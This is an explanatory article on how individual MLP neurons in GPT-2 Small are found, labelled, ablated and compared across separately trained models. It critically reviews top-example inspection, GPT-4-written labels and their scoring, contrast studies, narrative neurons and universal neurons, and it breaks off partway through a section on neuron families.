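# MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small: how single neurons are found, ablated and given functions

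## What a neuron in GPT-2 Small is

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Each takes text and predicts what comes next. The smallest, GPT-2 Small, has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest has 1.5 billion. GPT-2 Small is weak by current standards, but researchers still often use it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs from its internal workings. They use it because its weights are public, it runs on a laptop, and anyone can record or overwrite any number inside it while it runs.

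Those numbers include the outputs of 36,864 neurons. A neuron here is a small calculation and has little in common with a brain cell. It is easier to give a neuron a label such as "responds to commas" than to justify that label, and judging it requires some knowledge of what the neuron is connected to.

### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A leading space counts as part of the token, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space (Hugging Face, *GPT-2* documentation). Common words often have four variants, with and without the space and the capital. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that respond differently to these variants. A neuron described as responding to the word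 *on* may therefore respond to only some of its variants.

For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and a learned vector for its position, which can be any of 1,024 positions. Twelve layers then update it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts read the stream, compute a vector of 768 numbers and add it to the stream. A later part can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

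Before either part reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm standardises it:

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

The mean and variance are taken over the 768 entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. After this normalization, a component that reads the stream receives the proportions among the stream's entries and almost no information about their overall size.

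The output of the twelfth layer goes through a final LayerNorm and then the unembedding, a matrix that turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities. Shrinking every logit by the same factor keeps their ranking but makes the prediction less confident.

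GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the initial token vectors and the unembedding, which explains some of the disagreement about its size. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a model of the same design with two separate matrices, and it has 163 million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues list 160 million for GPT-2 Small, probably because they count the shared matrix twice. Older papers give 117 million, a mistake that OpenAI later corrected to 124 million.

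### Inside the MLP

With x standing for the residual stream at one token after LayerNorm, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in turns 768 numbers into 3,072. GELU, a simple curve, acts on each of the 3,072 separately. W_out turns the result back into 768 numbers for the stream. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is a neuron, and the formula comes apart neatly into one term for each:

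activation of neuron j = GELU(w_in,j · x + b_in,j)

MLP(x) = b_out + the sum over all j of (activation of neuron j) × w_out,j

Here w_in,j is row j of W_in and holds the neuron's input weights. Its dot product with x is large when x points in the direction of the input weights. Adding the bias b_in,j and applying GELU gives the neuron's activation, which scales the output weights w_out,j, column j of W_out. Each neuron therefore has 768 input weights, one bias and 768 output weights, for a total of 1,537 parameters. Together, the neurons account for about 57 million of the model's 124 million parameters.

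Researchers usually name a neuron by its layer and index, both counted from zero, so 11.2378 is unit 2378 of the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues multiply LayerNorm's learned scale γ into the input weights before analysing them, as do Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. This doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes the published input weights differ from those in the downloaded model.

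Neurons in the same layer cannot affect one another within a forward pass. At each token, they all read the same x, each activation depends only on that x and the neuron's own parameters, and the outputs reach the stream only as a finished sum. Forcing one neuron to a new value therefore does not change the other 3,071. Nor does it change the layer's neurons at other tokens, because only attention carries information between tokens and each layer's attention runs before its MLP. The earliest neurons that a change to neuron 5.100 can affect are in layer 6. A change in layer 11 can affect no other neurons and passes only through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, which makes the last layer the easiest to analyse. The effects of its neurons are still not additive, because the final LayerNorm divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream and softmax is not linear. Removing two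 neurons together can therefore do more or less damage than the two separate removals would suggest.

### The dip in GELU

Many networks use a simpler curve called ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoother alternative:

GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. They arrived at it by imagining a random switch that keeps the input with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. GELU is the average result. (GPT-2 uses a close approximation that they also gave, built from the tanh function.)

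For large positive inputs GELU is nearly the identity, so an input of 3 gives 2.996. An input of 1 gives 0.84, and 0 gives 0. Below zero the curve dips to a minimum of about −0.17, at an input near −0.75, then climbs back toward zero without reaching it as the input becomes more negative. Inputs of −2 and −0.1 both give about −0.046, so a slightly negative activation cannot be used to tell whether the neuron was close to responding or far from it.

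"Firing" is harder to define with GELU than with ReLU. In a ReLU network, a neuron can be said to fire when its output is not zero. By that rule, nearly every GPT-2 neuron fires on nearly every token, since GELU gives exactly zero only for an input of exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues count activations greater than zero, which is sensible, although it treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 5. A neuron that is "off" usually still adds a small negative multiple of its output weights to the stream. That multiple is never larger than 0.17 in size, while positive activations have no upper limit, so any large effects a neuron has come from positive activations. Setting a neuron to zero also doesn't quite put it in its resting state, and this small difference is relevant to the choice of ablation (switching a neuron off to see what changes).

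### Measuring a change in the prediction

Studies of these neurons often use four quantities. The loss at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss over a text, and lower is better. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over the whole vocabulary; it measures how spread out a prediction is and does not depend on which token came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a prediction P to a prediction Q is Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q departs from P.

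Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, and that switching off some neuron changed the model's prediction as follows.

| | Neuron on | Neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Loss if A comes next | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Loss if B comes next | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Perplexity if A comes next once and B once | 3.54 | 2.89 |

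The KL divergence from the first prediction to the second is 0.09. Token A ranks first in both, so comparing only the top predictions would show no change. The loss rises where A was the right answer and falls where it was B. Perplexity over the two cases together improves, because A is right only half the time and a probability of 0.8 was too high. The average loss change is −0.20, which hides the size of the change at each token because the rise and fall partly cancel. Stolfo and colleagues instead average the absolute changes, which gives 0.49 here.

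On one test set of real text, Thomas measured a loss of 3.500 (a perplexity of about 33) for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 3.944 (about 52) for his own model. Perplexity depends at least as much on the text as on the model. Hugging Face's model card lists the original GPT-2 Small's perplexity as 29.41 on WikiText2 and 75.20 on the One Billion Word benchmark. An ablated model's perplexity therefore means little without the intact model's perplexity on the same text.

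### Two sets of weights under one name

"GPT-2 Small" can refer to OpenAI's original model or to any of five later models that closely resemble it but were trained on different data and compute attention slightly differently. OpenAI trained the original on WebText, 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and never released the data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) trained the later five on the open dataset OpenWebText for 400,000 steps each, using a different random seed for each model, and saved 610 snapshots of each during training. The runs had kept crashing because numbers inside attention grew too large for 16-bit arithmetic, so the team used higher precision there and added an extra scaling of attention that depends on the layer.

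Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page lists the five models as Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse. Gurnee and colleagues call them GPT2-small-a to GPT2-small-e, and their GPT2-small-a is Alias.

Neurons with the same number in two of these models don't correspond to each other. Shuffling the 3,072 neurons of a layer doesn't change the function it computes, as long as each neuron's input weights, bias and output weights move together. Training starts from random values, so similar neurons are not expected to end up in the same position in different models. Stolfo and colleagues identify 11.2378 in OpenAI's weights as one of a few neurons that adjust the model's confidence, but unit 2378 in the last layer of Alias is unrelated to it. To find a counterpart, if there is one, a researcher has to compare how the neurons behave.

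### Why study single neurons at all

Reordering the neurons is about the only way to change them without changing what the layer computes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that reorderings are the only linear transformations of a GELU layer's units that can be applied before the nonlinearity and matched by a linear transformation after it. If the 3,072 values were rotated so that each new coordinate mixed many old ones, GELU would act on the mixtures and the layer would compute something else. Neurons are therefore said to form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture itself singles out these coordinates.

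The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on its own coordinates, so in theory its 768 axes should be arbitrary. In practice they are not entirely arbitrary, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute to the training algorithm, Adam, because it adjusts each coordinate separately. The effect seems modest. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single axes between pairs of models on 627 sentences, then repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's axes. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones, and it was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs. Their 12 models include GPT-2 Small, but they tested the models' hidden states and not MLP neurons, for which the architectural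 argument for privileged axes is stronger.

More direct evidence comes from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would account for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the stream. This is roughly what we would expect if neurons are special because of the nonlinearity. The ratio may not carry over to GPT-2 Small.

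One argument against treating single neurons as meaningful units is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. A common explanation is superposition. A space of 3,072 dimensions can hold only 3,072 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more at nearly right angles. A model could therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons, though two concepts that occur together would interfere somewhat. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts without representing any one by itself. De Varda and colleagues answer that polysemantic units can still be informative, since a unit that responds to several things may favour one of them more than a random blend of units would. This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than a label like "the comma neuron" implies.

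A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for those who give up on single neurons. It is a second network, trained separately on the recorded internal values of the first. Given a vector x of such values it computes

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is typically ReLU and f is a longer list than x, mostly zeros. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each non-zero entry of f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few non-zero entries, in the hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one thing. The rebuilding is never exact, and Arora and colleagues point out that features can be polysemantic too. A neuron, whatever its faults, is a part of the original model, and studying it requires no second network.

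### What a study can claim about a neuron

A neuron's structure allows three kinds of claim about it. The first is that it responds to X, meaning that its activation is high when X is present in the text. The evidence for this is a record of activations. The second is that it writes Y, meaning that its output weights push the residual stream, and perhaps the logits, in a particular direction. The evidence for this is the weights. The third is that the model relies on it for Z, meaning that predictions of kind Z change when someone intervenes on the neuron.

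None of these follows from the others. Gurnee and colleagues studied a retrained GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. They found neurons that lower the scores of a group of tokens, such as years, but are active far more often when the next token is from that group. A researcher who looked only at the activations might well have called them year-predicting neurons and gotten the sign of the effect wrong. The same model also contains many near-duplicate neurons, with several responding to the same token. Removing one of them might change very little, even if its label correctly described both what activates it and how it affects the output.

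## Finding neurons by recording what activates them

The oldest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of data through the network, keep the examples where the neuron's activation was highest, and look for a pattern in them. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who applied a version of it to image networks in 2009. Erhan looked for the input x that makes a neuron's activation h(x) as large as possible among inputs of a fixed size ρ:

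x* = argmax h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

Pixel values are continuous, so Erhan could start from a random image and gradually adjust it to raise the neuron's activation. Text can't be adjusted this way because tokens are discrete, so researchers who study language models usually search real text for the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

### What top examples leave out

Two public websites hold the results of such searches for GPT-2 Small. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope gives each neuron a page with the passages that activate it most. Neuronpedia also shows the logits that the neuron raises most and how often it is active, and has a box for testing new text. It displays short labels too, some from users and some from language models.

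The labels vary a lot in quality. Neuronpedia lists only one for neuron 0.2771, written by GPT-4 Turbo, which begins "There is no specific pattern or word that causes activation in Neuron 4". (The 4 is presumably the neuron's place in the prompt.) For neuron 0.0, Neuronpedia has two automatic labels with little in common. GPT-4 Turbo's is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's covers both mentions of one NBA player and runs of repeated numerals.

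Labels from people and models disagree too. A Neuronpedia user's label for 11.2779 lists the word "or", double spaces, slashes or "at" in sports, invocations of Allah, and numbers in fantasy-game rules. The automatic label mentions only numbers and the punctuation or units next to them. For 11.2446, Neuronpedia users picked out the token "Dis" in names, while the automatic label is "parts of words and cooking temperatures". Neuronpedia shows two unrelated labels for 11.2178, one listing words such as "already" and "no longer" and the other about online accounts. None of these labels has a score, so a visitor can't tell which is more accurate. Each could be right about a different part of what the neuron responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also points out that a concept need not be easy for humans to understand, so triggers that people see as unrelated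 may still have something in common.

Even a clear pattern in the top examples can mislead. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three possible labels compare as follows.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Images that do both, divided by images that do either |
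|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Top examples provide only the first column of scores, where "animal" does as well as "pet". Ruling out "animal" would require checking the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't appear in any list of top examples.

A neuron's top examples also depend on the text used. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single neuron in BERT, another language model, seemed to have one clear meaning on each dataset they tried, but a different one each time. In a set of trivia questions, its top examples were about song lyrics. In Wikipedia they were about historical events, and in books they were about taking objects out of containers. The neuron probably responds to all of these with different strengths, so its top examples show whichever strong trigger the dataset contains.

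A partial remedy is to write new text meant to disprove the hypothesis. Suppose a neuron activates on the last token of "Eiffel Tower", which GPT-2 splits into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Deleting "Eiffel" would show whether the earlier tokens matter, but not which of the three the neuron needs. Replacing them one at a time would show that. This method works well for one neuron but is infeasible for all 36,864 in GPT-2 Small.

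### Labels written and scored by another model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated the whole procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models. Neuronpedia's automatic labels for GPT-2 Small come from *oai_token-act-pair*, a version of the OpenAI procedure that Johnny Lin changed to support newer models.

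The procedure starts with the text excerpts that activate a neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the team ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and used the top 20, or 0.04% of the text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 receives five excerpts of 64 tokens, with the neuron's activation at each token rescaled from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then uses these to write a short label.

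A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then gets the label and some excerpts without their activations. It predicts the activation at every token. With a for the true activations and s for the predicted ones, the label's score is the correlation between them over all tokens:

score = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (s − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text might contain no strong activations to predict. The team therefore usually scored labels on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones.

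Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, which comes closer to testing whether the label captures what matters to the model:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is how far GPT-2 XL's predictions move when the simulator's guesses replace the neuron's real activations. D(mean) is how far they move when the neuron's average activation replaces them. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, averaged over tokens and texts. The score is 1 if the guesses leave the predictions unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average activation. This was the measure the team trusted most, but it took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

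OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, that just over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. When OpenAI instead searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to label, the average rose to 0.718, which suggests that the low scores were due largely to the neurons and less to GPT-4's labelling ability. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, so labels for GPT-2 Small's neurons might score somewhat better than those for GPT-2 XL's, though still not well.

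Even an explanation with a perfect score would not show what the neuron's activation is used for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in both cases.

### How well the scores hold up

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the method's highest-scoring labels, drawn from the roughly 1,700 that they counted with scores of 0.8 or above. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the label.

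The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels, and the text fit the label in 50% of activations. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on one "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels did carry information. But among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). The test was somewhat harsh because it counted any activation above zero.

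The original scoring could easily miss such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

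Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the neurons as the labels suggest. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They copied in a group of neurons' activations from a run on a different input and counted how often the answer changed to match that input. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups of the same size, except on tasks about numbers. Groups chosen by how closely their activation tracked the relevant words in the test inputs did much better.

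This comparison shows that the recorded activations contained information about what the model relies on, but the labels lost it. Even so, the groups that had an effect contained hundreds of neurons, and no task was found where changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

Oikarinen and colleagues later tested 18 scoring rules in two ways. They randomly deleted half of a correct label's matches to imitate a label that is too narrow, and they added false matches to imitate one that is too broad. A sound rule should give a lower score in both cases. Only five rules passed, including correlation and F1. Correlation failed when it was computed on a mixture of top and random excerpts, the version that Bills and colleagues mostly used.

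Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed how much of a score can come from the way the test is put together. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's top excerpts first. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that ignores the label and simply predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160 using the labels. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, which flatters it a little. The underlying problem is that the correlation mixes two abilities:

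score = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w measures how well the predictions pick out the right tokens within an excerpt, and r_b how well they pick out the right excerpts. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each excerpt's average activation for all of its tokens gives a score of exactly η, which was 0.288 for these neurons. A label can therefore get a respectable score by describing the general topic of the top excerpts, without identifying which words activate the neuron.

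Chen found a similar shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 Small, which concern sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons. Automatic labels still helped on ordinary passages without the shortcut, where one commercial model scored 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score obtained without using the label, which is easy to do and would have exposed the problem with the GPT-2 XL scores.

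A neuron can have several meanings even if its label scores well. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, though its label scored 0.93. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to address this by sorting a neuron's top examples into separate meanings before labelling them, but it still judges the result by correlation with the neuron's activations.

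### Comparing two kinds of text

In a contrast method, the researcher chooses a property, collects text with and without it, and ranks neurons by how differently they activate on the two. Researchers have used such comparisons to look for neurons tied to literary style, storytelling and semantic roles (who did what to whom). A related tool, the sparse probe, is a classifier that uses the activations of only a few neurons. Feucht and Bau describe a study led by Wes Gurnee that used single-neuron probes to find, for example, neurons that respond to Python code.

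A common way to measure the difference is Cohen's d, the gap between a neuron's mean activation on texts A and on texts B, divided by the standard deviation s within each group:

d = (mean_A − mean_B) / s

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers usually compute a t statistic, which for n_A and n_B samples is roughly

t = d × √( n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) )

A t value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant at the usual 5% level. For a given difference in mean activation, t grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If a neuron's mean activation differs by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, 100,000 tokens of each kind give a t of about 4.5 and a p-value below 0.00001. Any two kinds of text differ in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and few neurons will be completely unaffected by all of these, so with enough tokens nearly every neuron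 will differ significantly between nearly any two kinds of text. A significant difference can be a reason to test a neuron further, but it is very weak evidence that the neuron has anything to do with the property in question.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) came close to this limit. It compared neuron activations in the last eight layers of GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in those layers, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly at the 5% level, compared with about 1,600 expected by chance. Enkhbayar averaged activations over 156 chunks of Melville and 153 of GPT-4, and with samples of that size, an effect size (d) of about 0.22 is enough for significance.

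The differences may be less certain than the p-values imply. A 14,000-word story is perhaps 20,000 tokens, which would make only about 50 chunks at the stated length and overlap. The actual chunks probably overlapped much more than stated, but the test treats them as independent. The effect sizes are also unclear, since the text gives the largest d as 1.4 but the tables list one of 3.12.

Enkhbayar then set the activations of selected neurons to zero while the model continued three passages from *Bartleby*, and scored the continuations on short words, sentence length and commas. Zeroing the 50 most discriminating neurons in layer 21 raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997, though it should have dropped if the neurons produced Melville's style. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that activate on literary text may interfere with writing it.

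That is possible, but noise explains the results at least as well. Zeroing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, zeroing two made no difference, zeroing five lowered it by 8.0%, and zeroing ten raised it by 10.8%. Zeroing neurons across four layers at once lowered it by 20.7%. The model's output was partly random, there were only three prompts, and Enkhbayar reports no comparison with 50 random neurons. The score, which is built from word length and commas, may also improve when the writing gets worse. The study does show that 27,122 significant differences were of little help in predicting what ablation would do.

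### Neurons that track storytelling

A more careful study, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026), examines narrative and includes GPT-2 Small. It used 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, ranging from fairy tales to legal contracts. Three language models rated each passage from 1 to 5 on whether it follows a central character, presents a sequence of events and creates a world the reader can imagine. The average of these ratings is the passage's narrativity.

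For each neuron, the researchers averaged the activation over all tokens in a passage, then computed the Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks) between that average and narrativity. They kept neurons with a correlation of at least 0.5. With this many passages, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant, so their threshold is far stricter than a significance test. In GPT-2 Small, 2,534 neurons met the threshold, or 6.9% of the total, compared with 3,470 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,157 in Llama-3.1-8B.

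They tested the selected neurons on 394 other passages, which people had rated. They set all of a model's selected neurons to zero at every token except the first, and measured how much the loss rose on each passage. Leaving the first token unchanged makes sense because later tokens in these models attend to it heavily, and its residual stream contains unusually large values. Changing it could worsen the model's predictions throughout the passage for reasons unrelated to narrative.

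In GPT-2 Small, the rise in loss for the selected neurons correlated with narrativity at 0.84, compared with −0.04 for random sets of the same size. In both larger models, Gemma and Llama, the correlation for the selected neurons was 0.65. Liu and colleagues excluded GPT-2 Small from their writing tests because its stories were too incoherent, and from their benchmark tests because it scored near chance. In Gemma and Llama, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the narrativity of the models' stories by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model and the rating. Zeroing random sets lowered the ratings by about 0.1 or less. Effects on the benchmarks were small and inconsistent.

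This is much better evidence than a list of significant differences, but the correlation of 0.84 is less surprising than it looks. The researchers chose neurons that are more active on narrative passages, so setting them to zero changes more in those passages than in legal contracts. We should therefore expect some extra damage on narrative passages whatever the neurons do, and the random sets don't control for this. The correlation also describes which passages were damaged most, without measuring how large the damage was.

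Stories also differ from contracts and scientific abstracts in many simpler ways, such as having more names, dialogue and past-tense verbs. The same method also selected sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, and one with a correlation of 0.72 is labelled as relating to periods and commas. A fairer comparison would use equally large sets of neurons that track one of these simpler properties in the same passages. The researchers limit their causal claims to whole sets, so the result doesn't justify calling any one of the 2,534 neurons a narrative neuron.

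## Neurons that recur in separately trained copies

Comparing two kinds of text can find neurons only for properties that a researcher thought to look for. Researchers can avoid having to guess by training the same model several times from different random weights and selecting the neurons that recur. A neuron whose behaviour was an accident of its starting weights would be unlikely to recur, so one that appears in run after run is probably there because the text and the architecture make it useful, or at least easy to learn.

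Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons that recur across separately trained models to be monosemantic (responding to one thing) more often than the rest. Recurrence doesn't guarantee this, since several runs could settle on the same odd mixture of triggers. They tested the idea on Stanford's five GPT-2 Small models, a to e, which differ only in their random seed. Larger differences, such as new training data, would presumably leave fewer matches, so their count of recurring neurons is a rough upper limit.

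### Matching neurons across five runs

The team ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, through all five models and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. To compare neuron i in model a with neuron j in another model, they computed ρ(i, j), the Pearson correlation between the two neurons' activations across those tokens. OpenAI used the same measure to score labels. The comparison covers every layer, so each pair of GPT-2 Small models requires 36,864², or about 1.36 billion, correlations. For each neuron in model a, the team kept its highest correlation in each of the other four models.

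The highest of 36,864 correlations can be well above zero even for a neuron with no real counterpart. To find out how much to discount, the team multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a matrix of random numbers. This replaces the 3,072 neurons with 3,072 random mixtures of them, which carry essentially the same information. If neurons were no more special than any other directions, the best match among the mixtures, ρ̄, would be about as good as the best match among the neurons. The excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models:

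ϱ(i) = average over models b, c, d, e of [ max over j of ρ(i, j) − max over j of ρ̄(i, j) ]

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80, and its best match among the mixtures is 0.25 each time. Its excess correlation is the average of 0.80 minus 0.25, or 0.55, so it counts as universal. If its best match among the mixtures were 0.40 each time, the excess would be 0.40 and the neuron would not count, because arbitrary combinations of neurons would also match much of its activity.

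They acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. The method also compares neurons only in pairs, so it can miss a function that one model performs with a single neuron and another splits among several. If a neuron's activation in model a is the sum of the activations of k neurons in model b, and those k are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√k. That is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.50 for four, so a function split among four would fail the test.

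### How many neurons recur

In GPT2-small-a, 4.16% of neurons are universal, or roughly 1,530. The share is 1.23% in GPT2-medium-a, a retrained GPT-2 Medium with 98,304 neurons, though the text also gives a count of 1,253, which would be 1.27%. The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, trained by the research group EleutherAI.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. This would fit OpenAI's finding that neurons in larger models are harder to label. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small. Pythia also differs in its training data and in details of its design, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

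Duplicate neurons may account for part of the gap. The team found that the weights of different neurons are more alike in GPT2-small-a than in the other two models. If each run produces several near-copies of the same neuron, each copy can have a match in another run and is counted separately, so the percentage rises even though no additional behaviour recurs.

The matches seem reliable. In GPT2-medium-a, a neuron's best and worst matches across the four other models differ by only 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 among universal neurons, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually has one in all of them. The counterpart also tends to be at a similar depth, as we would expect if different layers have different functions.

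Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. That is reasonable for neurons far below the cut-off, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant, since a neuron with no counterpart may still matter a great deal to its own model.

### What universal neurons have in common

Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons in all three models tend to have larger weights and a strongly negative input bias, which keeps them off most of the time. Their inputs to GELU are usually negative but occasionally very positive, while those of most other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. The large weights suggest that these neurons are useful, because the models were trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

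We would expect a neuron that detects one specific thing to be mostly inactive and occasionally strongly active. But some of this pattern may come from the way similarity is measured. A few very large activations can dominate a Pearson correlation, so two neurons that respond to the same few strong triggers can correlate highly even if they disagree elsewhere. The baseline is also low for these neurons, because a random mixture of 3,072 neurons is unlikely to reproduce their rare spikes.

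To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the team first inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". The labels came from the vocabulary and from spaCy, a software library that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. The score for a label is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

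reduction = 1 − [ (1 − β) × variance where the label is no + β × variance where it is yes ] / total variance

β is the fraction of tokens with a yes. Consider a neuron that responds to a word making up 1% of tokens. On that word its activation has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and elsewhere it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01. The correct label gives a reduction of 0.82. A label that covers only half of the word's occurrences gives 0.41, and one that adds an equal number of irrelevant tokens gives 0.40.

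The test therefore penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad, whereas top examples can't expose labels that are too broad. For a yes-or-no label, the reduction equals the square of the correlation between label and activation. Correlation was one of the five measures that passed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. The test's weakness is that it can only be used to choose among labels that someone wrote down.

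### Families of universal neurons

Most of Gurnee and colleagues' examples come from GPT-2 Medium, so the layer numbers below refer to its 24 layers. The largest family consists of single-token neurons, which activate almost only when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. They occur mainly in the first two layers, which is a little surprising, since the model already has a learned vector for every token. The team suggests that these neurons extend that vector, letting the model store more about a token than the vector alone can hold.

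Alphabet neurons are a type of single-token neuron. Each activates most strongly on one letter standing alone and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. The team found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

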